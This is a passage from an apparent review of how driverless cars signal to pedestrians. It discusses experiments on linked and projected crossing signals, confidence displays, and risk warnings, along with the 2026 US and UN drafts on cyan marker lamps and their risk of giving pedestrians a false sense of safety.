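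Another remedy is to connect the cars so that none signals green until every lane is safe. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) tested this with 32 people on a virtual road with one lane in each direction. The near-lane car always stopped. In the far lane, a driverless car yielded, a human driver yielded, or no vehicle yielded. With unlinked signals, the stopped car projected a green crossing over its own lane whatever happened in the far lane. With linked signals, the crossing stayed red until the far lane was also safe.

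All 29 collisions happened in the far lane. There were seven in 96 trials with no signals, ten with unlinked signals and twelve with linked ones. These differences are not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that linking signals makes people less safe, but it also gives no evidence that linking protects them. People felt safer with either kind of signal than with none, yet collided at least as often, which is consistent with false safety. However, the counts are small and the simulated cars had no emergency brakes.

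Only three of the 29 collisions came from misreading a signal. Thirteen came from misjudging the time or distance, partly because of the headset, and ten from assuming that driverless cars would always stop or at least slow down. The three pedestrians who misread the signal all thought a green crossing from an unlinked car applied to the whole road. One of them had read about linked signals beforehand and thought these cars were linked too. On a street with both linked and unlinked cars, teaching people about linked signals could make this mistake more common.

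Linking the signals also removed most of the time saving. People set off after 10.5 seconds with unlinked signals, 12.2 with linked ones and 12.8 with none. The red crossing was hard to interpret, because a zebra pattern means people may cross and red means they may not. Some participants refused to step out at all, others became more watchful, and seven of those who had received no explanation treated the red crossing like any other. In the trials where nobody yielded in the far lane, the crossing stayed red even when there were gaps long enough to cross. The researchers designed it this way because a linked system with a weak connection would have to be cautious, but people who often see a needless red may learn to ignore it.

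A simpler clue was that the unlinked crossing covered only half of the road, and five participants realised from this that it applied only to the near lane.

### Paths drawn on the ground

A projection of where a car will go or stop can show the limits of its signal without singling out a person. The paired experiment used a projected crossing for this reason. In the 2021 experiment with two pedestrians, a projected crossing had been the best of four designs at helping people tell whether the car was stopping for them. It also made them less willing to cross when the car was stopping for someone else.

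*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) applied the idea to places without lanes or kerbs, where nobody has clear priority. Small driverless vehicles moved through a virtual campus at up to ten kilometres an hour. Each projected its intended path for the next three seconds as a cyan strip up to about eight metres long. The strip changed as the vehicle adjusted its speed to the distance of nearby pedestrians. Eighteen people walked among several vehicles without projections, among several with them, and near a single vehicle with one.

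Among several vehicles, people reported less mental effort and felt safer with projections than without them. They reported even less effort with a single vehicle that had a projection, but their ratings of safety and trust did not differ significantly between one signalling vehicle and several. The study included no single vehicle without a projection, so part of this further reduction in effort may have come from having fewer vehicles to avoid.

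In interviews, eight people said they were more aware of whether a vehicle was turning or going straight. Seven had trouble telling when one was slowing or stopping while several projections were in view. A projected path shows direction well, so pedestrians don't mistake a signal from a vehicle heading elsewhere for one meant for them. It shows less clearly whether the vehicle is yielding, which is what someone about to step in front of it most needs to know. Participants suggested adding a sound for stopping, but with several vehicles nearby, pedestrians would again have to work out which one had made it.

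Projections can also be hard to see in bright daylight, in bad weather or on uneven ground, none of which the virtual campus had. Eight of the 18 participants felt that the paths intruded on space where pedestrians should come first. The researchers suggest delaying or smoothing the projected path where there are many vehicles, to reduce rapid changes. That would make the path easier to read, but it would then lag behind what the vehicle was about to do.

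The study collected ratings and comments but did not measure close calls. One participant who walked near the single vehicle said, "I believe the vehicle won't hit me". That belief was correct on the virtual campus, because the vehicles were programmed to respond to pedestrians. But a projected path shows where a vehicle plans to go, and a vehicle that has not detected a pedestrian can project an accurate path straight through her.

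## Displays that show how sure the car is

A yielding light or a projected path shows what a car's software plans to do, but not how likely the plan is to succeed. Some researchers have therefore proposed showing pedestrians how confident the software is. In the hypothetical wet-night example, where the car stops 70 times in 100 instead of 95, an accurate display would show pedestrians 70%.

### What a truthful figure requires

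The software has to estimate whether the car will stop for the pedestrian, because that is what she cares about. Suppose that on a wet night the car detects 80 of every 100 pedestrians and stops for 87.5% of those it detects. If it never stops for people it has missed, it stops for 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of all pedestrians. But the car can show a figure only to people it has detected, and for them the correct figure is 87.5%.

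Detection software usually attaches a score to each object it recognises, but a score of 0.9 does not guarantee that the software is right nine times in ten. Engineers have to check the scores against recorded drives. They take the approaches in which the display would have shown 90% and count how many ended in a stop. If only 80% did, the display has to show a lower figure.

A display can pass this check overall and still be wrong in conditions that matter. Suppose it showed 90% in 1,000 approaches, and the car stopped in 760 of 800 by day and 140 of 200 on wet nights. The car stopped 900 times in all, so the display was right on average, but it was 20 points too high on wet nights. Engineers therefore have to repeat the check for each combination of weather, light and type of street, and each time they need about 3,500 approaches to establish a rate of 90% to within one percentage point.

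Designers also have to choose between showing the car's confidence on a scale and signalling only when it passes a threshold. Someone who steps out at once saves a few seconds if the car stops and risks serious injury if it doesn't. If the injury is 1,000 times as bad as the wait, stepping out makes sense only when the chance of a stop is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. A person who also watches the car brake can accept a lower figure from the display. On its own, a display of 90% is a reason to wait, even though it may seem high. This favours a light that comes on only above a high threshold, or a display with two or three levels, over a scale from 0 to 100.

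Pedestrians have a second or two to read a confidence display. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) includes the general requirement that other road users interpret a signal correctly in any light or weather and from any distance or viewing angle. This requirement is especially hard for a confidence display to meet, because the fog or glare that lowers the software's confidence also makes the display harder to see.

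### Ninety per cent and twenty per cent

In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first experiment on communicating a car's uncertainty to pedestrians. The 26 participants, aged 18 to 34, wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across a simulated two-lane street at night. A driverless car approached from the right and began to brake 35 metres away. After stopping, it projected a green zebra crossing onto the road.

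The researchers varied whether the car conveyed its confidence by text or by movement, and whether that confidence was high or low. In the text conditions, a screen on the front displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20%, and the car braked steadily. In the movement conditions, the car showed no percentage. It slowed from 11 metres a second to 4 and sped up to 6 to suggest high confidence, or slowed to 2 and sped up to 7 to suggest low confidence, and then stopped.

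Each person experienced all four combinations, in an order balanced across participants. Nobody explained the cues or mentioned that the car would always stop, and in the practice session it had driven past without slowing. After each condition, participants answered questionnaires about safety, trust and the overall experience.

Participants rated text higher than movement and high confidence higher than low. The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors and to lasting differences between people.

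| Rating | Text rather than movement | High rather than low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How certain the car seemed | 0.49 (p < 0.001) | 0.28 (p = 0.004) |
| Perceived safety | 0.46 (p < 0.001) | 0.44 (p < 0.001) |
| Trust | 0.36 (p = 0.001) | 0.31 (p = 0.003) |
| User experience | 0.30 (p = 0.003) | 0.40 (p < 0.001) |

These effects are large, but they don't show better calibration. Calibrated trust is higher for reliable cars than for unreliable ones, and this car stopped every time, whether the display showed 20% or 90%. The lower trust at 20% therefore matched no difference in what the car did. The result does show that people trust the car less when they see a low figure, which is necessary for a confidence display to work. It doesn't show whether they lower their trust by the right amount.

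Luo and colleagues found higher average trust with text than with movement. They found no interaction between display type and confidence level on trust, so they had no evidence that text separated high from low confidence any better than movement did. With 26 people, they could easily have missed a modest interaction. They conclude that text raised trust, safety and user experience whatever confidence level it conveyed, which is worrying for a display meant to calibrate trust.

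Even the change in average trust may not come from the text. The car braked smoothly in the text conditions and unevenly in the others, so participants may just have disliked the uneven braking. On average, participants perceived a car displaying 20% as more confident than the cars that conveyed confidence through movement. The experiment also had no car that braked smoothly without displaying a percentage, so it is unclear whether adding one raises or lowers trust. One of the three safety questions was about how clearly participants could perceive the vehicle's signals, which favours a bright screen.

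The percentages were also ambiguous. Luo and colleagues meant them as the car's confidence that it had detected the pedestrian and understood that she wanted to cross. They reasoned that a car with low confidence would stop as a precaution. By that meaning, a car could accurately show 20% and still be certain to stop. One participant said they would feel safe to cross at 90% and would wait at 20%, treating the figure as the chance that the car would stop. Others would not have crossed until it reached 100%.

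In interviews, 12 people said the information about uncertainty made them feel safer, and 10 said it made them feel less safe. Twelve said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. So although trust rose on average, it fell for some people.

To test calibration, researchers would need cars that stop about as often as their displays predict. A good display would widen the gap in pedestrians' trust between cars that deserve it and cars that don't, even if average trust stayed the same.

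### Running live software in a simulator

The percentages in the 2025 experiment did not come from detection software. *TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality testbed that could remove this weakness. In most earlier experiments, researchers fixed the signal's behaviour before the participant arrived. The testbed's simulator streams the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian to a separate program, which decides what to display. The simulator then shows the result while the pedestrian is still deciding.

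Researchers can also set rain and visibility, connect up to four people at once, and record movement, gaze and heart rate for each crossing. They could therefore run detection software that performs worse in simulated rain, display its real confidence and see whether pedestrians' trust changes with it. The first two demonstrations did not test this. One involved drivers turning left across the path of a driverless car. The other, with 32 pedestrians, used a signal that appears only when the car and the pedestrian seem to disagree about who goes first.

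Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, had developed that signal. From positions and speeds, the software estimates how strongly the pedestrian tends to go first (a) and how strongly the car does (b), each between 0 and 1. It combines them into a score:

score = a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a)

The display's score combines the pedestrian's and the car's tendencies to go first. If these were independent probabilities, the score would be the chance that exactly one of the two goes first. With the pedestrian at 0.95 and the car at 0.05, she is likely to go first and the car to wait. The score is 0.905, above the cut-off of 0.9, and the display stays dark. If both tend to go first, at 0.8 and 0.7, the score falls to 0.38 and the display lights up. The score is also 0.38 if both tend to wait, at 0.2 and 0.3, so the display lights up then too.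 Sun and colleagues set the underlying boundaries from 275 real encounters filmed by drones at junctions without traffic lights, and the software classified about 95% of the sampled moments correctly.

They compared this selective display with no display and with one that always came on when the car was 25 metres away. A yielding car displayed "WALK" and a car that drove on displayed "DON'T WALK". With no display, people began to cross 6.9 seconds after first looking at a yielding car. This fell to 5.4 seconds with the fixed-distance display and 4.8 seconds with the selective one. People rated their attention to the surrounding traffic at 7.3 out of 10 with no display, 6.3 with the fixed-distance display and 7.0 with the selective one.

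*TransCAVE-E* gives the gains from the selective display as 12.8% when the car yielded and 13.0% when it drove on. In Sun and colleagues' published results, both percentages match figures for the yielding car. When the car yielded, the whole encounter took 12.8% less time with the fixed-distance display than with none, and 13.0% less with the selective display than with the fixed-distance one.

In 15 of the 32 trials where the car drove on, the selective display stayed dark, presumably because the pedestrian was already hanging back. But someone who has learned to expect "DON'T WALK" on cars that will not stop could take a dark display as permission to cross. The score also measures agreement about who goes first, and the display never gave a false message, so the experiment did not test trust in a car that may fail to stop.

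### Signals that follow time, rain and blind spots

Other recent displays show levels of something a car can measure more easily than its own chance of failing. In *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025), the lights were green when the car was at least 5.1 seconds from arriving, yellow from there down to 3.7 seconds, and red below that. Twenty-four people watched videos of cars that never yielded and pressed a key whenever they would cross. The road was seven metres wide, which takes five seconds to walk at an ordinary pace, so green roughly meant there was time to cross.

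With all three colours, people accepted more of the long gaps and rejected more of the short ones than with four of the five simpler versions. The fifth, which showed only the green light, worked about as well. The researchers wanted to soften the rapid colour changes, which are hard to avoid because yellow lasts only 1.4 seconds on a car that keeps its speed.

*Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared traffic in which all, half or none of the cars had risk displays. With displays on every car, the probability that people crossed rose more steeply with the size of the gap than it did with no displays. In Lee and See's terms, this is better resolution, and it shows in decisions as well as ratings. Streets will have a mix of cars with and without displays for years, and when only half of the cars had them,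 people needed more mental effort and were less aware of the situation than when all did.

Pedestrians do not seem to allow fully for how rain affects a car's ability to stop. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, simulated a two-lane street on which driverless trucks in the near lane could hide a car in the far lane. They set the trucks' braking distance from 50 kilometres an hour at 18 metres in dry weather and 22 metres in rain. The 54 participants crossed more cautiously around trucks than around cars, but rain weakened this extra caution even though the trucks needed more room to stop.

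They also tested warnings in the most dangerous combination, with trucks, rain and a hidden car that did not yield. The truck displayed "Caution blind spot" on its body, the hidden car projected the same words onto the road ahead of it, or an alarm sounded. The projection worked best, improving safety margins and making people more aware of the risk. The researchers tested the warnings only in this combination, so the study does not rule out that people would relax too much on a street where no warning appears.

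### The person the car has not seen

The most serious objection to confidence displays is that a car cannot warn someone it has not detected. In 1,000 approaches on the invented wet night, the car fails to detect 200 people and fails to stop for another 100 whom it has detected. In two-thirds of the 300 failures, therefore, the pedestrian sees no confidence figure. An expert consulted for *Towards Adaptive External Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* made a similar point about adaptive signals in general, which depend on sensors that low light, bad weather and obstructions impair.

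Pedestrians could treat a dark display as a warning, but only if every car has a display, because cars without one look the same. Displays could instead warn about conditions, such as heavy rain or a parked van blocking the car's view, which software can detect without detecting a pedestrian. The "Caution blind spot" message did not depend on detecting the pedestrian either.

A pedestrian could also signal to the car first. In *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs*, Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026) built a system in which someone wearing an augmented-reality headset asks a car to stop by speaking or gesturing. The request travels by radio, so in principle it could reach a car whose cameras had missed her. The car's software decides whether to comply, and the headset displays the answer. Someone who gets no answer knows not to rely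 on the car. The design requirements include handling uncertainty and refusal visibly. The researchers surveyed 124 people about the cues and measured the prototype's delays and errors, but did not test whether the answers improve crossing decisions. The system also excludes anyone without a headset.

### Confusion and habit

Confidence displays may also confuse people. Four of the 26 participants in the 2025 experiment thought the percentage was the car's battery level, and one at first took the screen for an advertisement. Eight thought it unnecessary to communicate uncertainty. Spoken messages can convey doubt without a percentage. *Towards Adaptive External Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study with visually impaired people in which the message "I'm stopping, you can cross" was shortened to "I'm stopping" when a manually driven vehicle was present. The shorter message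 conveys doubt only to someone who knows the longer one, so people would have to learn both. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* reports that a brief introduction can help people learn signals without text faster, but its signals were lights rather than spoken messages.

Hesitation can be the right response, since the display is meant to make pedestrians wait when the car is unsure. It becomes dangerous if the percentage drops when a pedestrian is already in the lane. The percentages in 2025 stayed fixed during each approach, and Luo and colleagues suggest testing displays that update. Such a display could also draw people's eyes away from the car. *Real-World Validation of Dynamic Text-based eHMIs for Pedestrian Interaction with Autonomous Shuttles* (2025) reports that pedestrians in South Korea who met a shuttle with a text announcing its imminent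 departure gave the text more weight than the vehicle's movement when deciding whether to cross.

The objection that people will learn to ignore the display is harder to answer. Well-designed software slows the car when confidence is low, so most low figures will be followed by a stop. By Laplace's rule, a pedestrian who has seen ten cars marked 20%, all of which stopped, should put the chance that the next one stops at 92%, so she would be right to ignore the figure. The remedy is to display a chance of stopping that accounts for the car's precautions, and only when it matters, as Sun and colleagues did with their signal. But low figures would then be so rare that pedestrians might never learn to act on them.

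### A figure or a light tied to the brakes

A simpler rule is to turn on the yielding light only once the car has begun to brake. None of the experiments described here compares this rule with a graded display, but the wet-night example shows what each could offer. Assume that all 800 cars that detect the pedestrian begin to brake, and that 100 then slide or lose track of her. Assume also that the software can sort these 800 approaches into 500 with a 98% chance of a stop and 300 with a 70% chance.

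| What the pedestrian sees | Approaches | Car stops | Car does not stop | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking light | 800 | 700 | 100 | 87.5% |
| Graded display: 98% | 500 | 490 | 10 | 98% |
| Graded display: 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| Nothing, under either rule | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0% |

People who wait whenever they see 70% avoid 90 of the 100 failures, and 210 of them wait for a car that would have stopped. That is worthwhile on a wet night, but it requires software that can tell the two groups apart. If it can't, the display has to show 87.5% on all 800 approaches, and pedestrians can't distinguish the cars any better than they could with the light.

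The braking light does not need a probability estimate, and pedestrians can check it against the car's movement. But it gives less notice than a light that comes on earlier, and it also comes on when the car is slowing for queuing traffic.

A car could combine the two rules without displaying a percentage for pedestrians to interpret at the kerb. Its light would come on only when the car is braking and the software estimates at least a 98% chance that it will stop. On the wet night, 500 cars would show the light, and ten of them would fail to stop. The 210 people whose car was stopping without a light would lose a few seconds, but they could still see it slow down.

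Engineers would still have to check the estimate in each kind of weather, because a 98% threshold is reliable only if the estimate is accurate. Even with an accurate estimate, one in 50 cars showing the light would fail to stop, far more than the one in 1,000 that would justify stepping out based on the light alone.

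## The 2026 US proposal for steady cyan lamps on driverless cars

In October 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed steady status signals, lamps that would show only that a car is driving itself. Unlike a light tied to the brakes or to the car's estimate of whether it will stop, they would not change from moment to moment.

### What the draft would allow

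The proposal would amend Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, which specifies the lamps and reflectors required on new vehicles in the United States. NHTSA announced it on 23 October and published it on 26 October in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as document 2026-21794. Comments were due by 25 November. Much of the draft would remove obstacles for cars without a steering wheel or pedals, a revision NHTSA had announced in September 2025. For example, some requirements for turn-signal, hazard-light and headlight controls would apply only to vehicles a person can drive.

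Carmakers could choose whether to fit the cyan lamps. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), an equipped car would have one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, at least 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground. They would shine steadily and switch on and off together. They could be lit while an automated driving system controls the car and nobody inside has to watch the road, and would have to go off when somebody does. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* adds that a single front or rear lamp would sit on the car's centreline, that the lamps would stay visually separate from other lights, and that the car could carry no other cyan lights along its body.

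Under the condition about watching the road, an empty robotaxi could light its lamps, and so could a private car whose owner sits at the wheel reading, if the system allows it. A test car that steers and brakes for itself while an employee supervises could not. Neither could a car with driver support, even if the driver had fallen asleep, because the condition concerns what the driver is required to do.

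*The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (O'Neill, 2026) describes a broader rule, under which the lamps would be on whenever the vehicle operates. A robotaxi would then keep them lit while a technician drove it back to the depot, wrongly indicating that the car was driving itself. EconoTimes and Potter both report that the lamps would be on only while the car drives itself, and most of the argument for the lamps depends on that condition.

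NHTSA made the proposal because it wants police and other road users to be able to tell self-driving cars from human-driven ones, Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) reports. It also fears that a patchwork of different lights could confuse or distract other drivers. These reasons include pedestrians only as some of the "other road users". EconoTimes reports that NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and says it has too little information to require the lamps on all automated vehicles.

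The proposal probably bars the lamps from flashing because of the existing standard, which makes turn signals and hazard lights flash and requires most other lamps to stay steady. A driver could therefore mistake a flashing cyan lamp for a turn signal or an emergency vehicle's light. The ban also affects pedestrians, because many of the yielding signals tested in experiments were light bands that pulsed or swept, several of them cyan. Carmakers could not make the new lamps pulse this way or add a cyan band that did.

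### From the "Bresbulb" to a draft UN regulation

Nevada officials debated an outside signal in 2011, while they were writing rules for automated driving. The legal scholar Smith recalls in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that Bruce Breslow, the head of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, named it the "Bresbulb". In May 2019 the engineering body SAE International issued a recommended practice for such lamps, J3134, which envisions turquoise as their colour. The current version, SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), gives guidelines for their performance, installation and switching. Carmakers follow it voluntarily, but NHTSA drew its lamp specifications from it.

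Potter traces the idea to Mercedes-Benz, although the SAE practice is about four years older than the company's tests. Between 2023 and 2025 Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lights in California and Nevada on cars with Drive Pilot, and it has also tried them in Germany. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, so the car drives itself in limited conditions and the person at the wheel may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. It works on motorways, where pedestrians don't cross, so these tests can reveal little about pedestrians.

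Many countries, though not the United States, apply UN vehicle regulations. GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, submitted initial specifications for the lamps to the UN's working party on vehicle lighting in October 2024, in *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp (ADS ML)* (2024). A year later, the working party's chair and the experts from France, Japan and the European parts suppliers supported making the lamps visible from all sides of the car, so that pedestrians as well as police could see them, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes regulators' papers.

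The drafts then became less strict. The June 2026 specifications that GlobalAutoRegs summarises made front and rear lamps compulsory. By September, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) covered lamps only "if fitted" and included a tentative statement that would allow them to be prohibited. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) describes a separate September paper to the same task force, which lists the lamps' purposes as social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and letting emergency vehicles through.

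| | US draft, October 2026 | UN papers, June and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Optional | Front and rear compulsory in June, "if fitted" in September |
| When lit | Only while nobody inside has to watch the road | Automatically, while the car drives itself; the June text bans manual switching |
| Lowest position | 38 cm | 25 cm (June) |
| Flashing | Not allowed | Not allowed, though the lamps may dim at night (September paper) |
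| Turn signals | Cyan lamps stay visually separate | A shared unit is allowed if the cyan lamp goes dark on the side that is signalling (September paper) |

Under the September paper's rule on turn signals, a pedestrian about to cross the side street a car is turning into could see the amber light flashing with no cyan lamp beside it, although the car was still driving itself. The US draft avoids this because all the lamps switch on and off together.

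Smith quotes a recommendation from the United Nations' Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety that highly automated vehicles give other road users "sufficient information about their status and intention". The cyan lamps would show a vehicle's status but not its intention.

Smith reports that at least one developer's robotaxis in China have similar lamps, and Potter says China is studying ways to identify more highly automated cars. In a Chinese shopping mall, Smith also saw the colour on new cars that had only driver support, from more than one manufacturer. He doubts that the public yet associates turquoise with automated driving, but worries that the colour will become useless if cars that cannot drive themselves display it.

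### The case for a lamp with one meaning

The false light in Leeds signalled a stop that the car never made. A status lamp cannot fail in that way, because it shows whether the car is driving itself, which the software records, while a stopping signal depends on a prediction. The cyan lamp is false only if it is lit while a person is driving or has to supervise, and an inspector can check for that fault without knowing anything about pedestrians.

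The lamp is most clearly useful to police. Smith describes an officer who sees a person sleeping or playing video games in a moving car and wonders whether that person should be paying attention. If the rules work, a lit lamp shows the officer that the person doesn't have to. It also shows an ambulance driver that nobody at the wheel of the car ahead will notice a wave.

Pedestrians could use the lamp for a similar purpose. Many look for eye contact with the person in the driving seat, but a passenger in the front of a robotaxi may smile at them and have no control over the brakes. A pedestrian who knows what the lamp means can ignore the smile and watch the car.

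Pedestrians can infer less from the absence of a lit lamp than from its presence. If 100 of the 1,000 cars on a street are driverless and half of those have the lamps, 50 of the 950 cars without a lit lamp are driverless, or about one in 19. If 500 of the 1,000 are driverless and still only half have lamps, the share rises to 250 of 750, or one in three. A pedestrian who had learned to expect a human watching the road in every car without a lit lamp would then often be wrong. Making the lamps compulsory, as the UN draft did in June, would remove this error, but NHTSA says it lacks the information to justify that.

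The same draft would not settle what the lamps should do when a car is standing still. GlobalAutoRegs' *AV signalling* (2026) lists a July 2026 question to governments about whether the lamps should apply to parked cars. The answer affects anyone who walks out between two parked vehicles, because an empty ordinary car will stay where it is but a waiting robotaxi may pull away. If the robotaxi's lamps go dark when it parks, pedestrians lose a warning when they also can't judge by the car's movement.

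### Reading the lamp as "this car has seen me"

A pedestrian may take a light facing her to mean that the car has detected her, but a car can drive itself without having done so. The wording of an explanation might also encourage this misreading, since people can easily hear "this car is watching the road by itself" as "this car is watching you". Cyan is also close to the slightly bluish green that traffic signals use to mean "go". None of the experiments described here asked people whether a steady cyan lamp meant that the car had seen them, so the misreading is a plausible danger, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

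The closest evidence on the proposed lamps comes from studies of light bands. In the videos by Lau and colleagues, a steady band slightly raised trust and made vehicles that drove on seem safer, but it did not make people significantly more willing to cross. In the 2021 virtual-reality experiment, it had no effect. These results are evidence against the idea that a steady light by itself leads people to step into the road.

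The more worrying result for NHTSA comes from the repeated encounters that Faas, Kraus and colleagues tested, in which a failure to yield was more dangerous for people who had seen only a status signal. Cars with the lamps in the US draft would also have only a status signal. But driverless cars without the lamps have no signal, and the experiment did not include such a car. It supports adding an intent signal but does not show whether removing the status signal would help.

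The lamp can do harm even when it is accurate and pedestrians read it correctly. On the invented street, half the cars are driverless and yield 95 times in 100 by day, while human drivers yield 60 times. A hypothetical pedestrian steps out without waiting for a car to slow if she thinks the chance that it will stop is at least 90%. When she cannot tell the cars apart, she puts that chance at 77.5% and waits for every car to slow. With the lamps, she correctly puts it at 95% for the lit cars and starts stepping out in front of them before they slow. By day, 5 in 100 fail to stop. On the wet night, the lit cars yield only 70 times in 100, so if she carries on as before, 30 in 100 fail to stop.

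A pedestrian can also recognise a driverless car by its empty driving seat, so the lamp only affects her response to cars she would not otherwise have recognised, though there may be many of these. At the German junction where a hidden driver made a car look driverless, fewer than one in five pedestrians and cyclists identified it as automated. A lamp would presumably raise that share, so that more people would act on what they already believe about driverless cars. Some believe that these cars always stop, and they could use the lamp to pick out cars to take risks in front of.

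Under the draft, the lamp could not correct her judgement on the wet night, because it has to shine steadily. The September paper at the United Nations also rules out changes in brightness, except for dimming in the dark. Conditions affect the lamp only through the system's operating limits, which are the roads, speeds and weather in which the manufacturer allows it to drive. A Level 3 car that hands control back in heavy rain would turn its lamps off then, but a robotaxi whose limits include heavy rain would show the same lamps as on a dry afternoon.

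### Studies of the lamps themselves

United Nations regulators have received some research on marker lamps. In October 2024 Japan reported two experiments on how people perceive the lamps in two different layouts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) records a Japanese survey of drivers in Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany on whether the lamps are needed. The answers matter for public acceptance, but they reflect the view from inside a car. To assess false safety, regulators need to know whether pedestrians start crossing sooner, look less or misjudge more often when a lamp is lit.

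The band experiments are only a rough substitute for tests of marker lamps. Most of the test vehicles had a light strip running round the body or the windscreen, while the US draft allows at most two lamps on each side of the car. The June specifications at the United Nations set the front lamp at 50 to 300 candela by day, but UN rules require at least 400 for daytime running lights, so in sunshine the white light next to the cyan lamp would be brighter. Some people in the Leeds pilot tests overlooked a whole band until the researchers made it brighter, so a pedestrian could easily miss one or two small lamps.

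This suggests that the effects Lau and colleagues measured would be smaller on a real street at first, though repeated exposure could increase them. The participants watched twelve short clips, whereas somebody who lives in a city with robotaxis may see the lamps several times a day for years, nearly always on cars that stop. If trust grows with familiarity, as it did over three weeks of sessions in the work that Hensch and colleagues cite, a study of first impressions will underestimate it.

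### What a rule could require

NHTSA could do most to protect the lamp's meaning by reserving the colour for driverless cars. Suppose that 100 driverless cars on a street have lit lamps and 400 cars with driver support have decorative turquoise ones. A pedestrian who sees the colour is looking at a driverless car only one time in five. Smith urges regulators to look out for turquoise on new, imported and retrofitted vehicles. He notes that China's industry ministry has told developers of driver support not to exaggerate what it can do, and that the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 prohibits marketing likely to confuse people about automation. A ban on turquoise lamps on other cars would be easier to enforce than either rule, since an inspector only has to look at the car. It would stop false signals, but pedestrians could still over-trust true ones.

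A rule could also pair the cyan lamps with a signal that shows when the car is yielding. This remedy has the most direct evidence, from the repeated encounters in which the intent signal stayed dark when the car failed. It would bring back the danger of a light wrongly showing that the car is yielding, and NHTSA would have to choose a signal while researchers still dispute whether cars need one at all. The cyan lamps could not signal yielding because they have to stay steady. A carmaker that added a separate lamp would face the existing rule, which Smith quotes, against any additional lamp that impairs the effectiveness of the required ones.

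Robotaxi companies could also be required to explain, in their apps and on posters in each city where they operate, that a lit lamp means nobody inside is watching the road, not that the car has detected anyone. The closest thing to a test of this is the briefing in the 2021 virtual-reality experiment, which implied that the steady band did not guarantee a stop. But every participant received the briefing, so the experiment cannot show whether people ignored the band because of the warning or because the band was a weak signal. Researchers could test this by giving the warning to only half of the participants and including cars that don't stop.

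NHTSA could instead restrict the lamps to the rear of the car, out of view of people crossing in front. Police and drivers who might be puzzled by the car's behaviour are usually behind it, so they would still see the lamps. Pedestrians in front would see what they see today, but they would miss the useful information that the person in the front seat is not in charge. The UN working party has leaned towards lamps visible from every side. None of the experiments described here compares rear-only lamps with lamps visible from every side.

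A stricter rule would tie the lamps to how the car drives, allowing them to be lit only in conditions where the car yields at least 95 times in 100. On the hypothetical wet night, the car would then have to hand over to a human or stay parked. Pedestrians who had learned by day to expect 95 would no longer overestimate how often a lit car yields by 25 points after dark, because every lit car would yield at least that often. There would be fewer driverless cars on wet nights, and a regulator would have to measure how often each system yields in each kind of weather. NHTSA's draft covers the lamp's colour, position and switching, which are much easier to check.

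Because the lamps would be optional, a robotaxi company could also run a trial without special permission, with lamps on half of its otherwise identical cars. Suppose pedestrians step out before the car has begun to slow in 1% of encounters with unlit cars and 1.2% of encounters with lit ones. The company would then need about 43,000 encounters with each kind of car to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would need more if its cars kept meeting the same people, but their sensors already have to track pedestrians, which would make the data easier to collect. The harder problem is that people who learn what a lit lamp means may start to treat unlit cars differently too. To measure that, the trial would have to compare whole districts or cities, some with lamps on every car and some with none.

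## Driverless cars and pedestrians on real streets

Most of the experiments described so far used headsets, simulators or videos. Tests on real roads are rare. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on external signals and found ten about on-road tests or places where driverless cars already operate. They also cite an earlier review, which found that virtual reality studies tend to clearly favour signals, while tests with physical vehicles give mixed results.

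### Crossing in front of a real vehicle

In *Go Ahead, Please!* (Loew, Graefe and colleagues, 2022), 30 people, most of them students, walked a set course on the premises of the Technical University of Munich, among other vehicles and pedestrians. They thought they were testing GPS tracking. On the way they met a BMW that looked driverless because a seat cover hid the driver. It approached at 20 kilometres an hour and stopped for them every time.

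Each person met the car 12 times, three times without a signal and three times with each of three cyan signals. The first was a light band that pulsed slowly to show that the car was giving way. The second lit only a short section of the band, and this section followed the pedestrian to show that the car had detected them. The third combined the pulsing band with a lamp aimed at the pedestrian.

People started crossing 2.30 seconds after the car began to brake when it had no signal, and 1.41 seconds after when it showed the pulsing band. So the time saving found in simulators also appears outdoors. The evidence is thin, though, because data from one of the two crossing points were unusable, and the published test statistic implies that the comparison included only 23 people.

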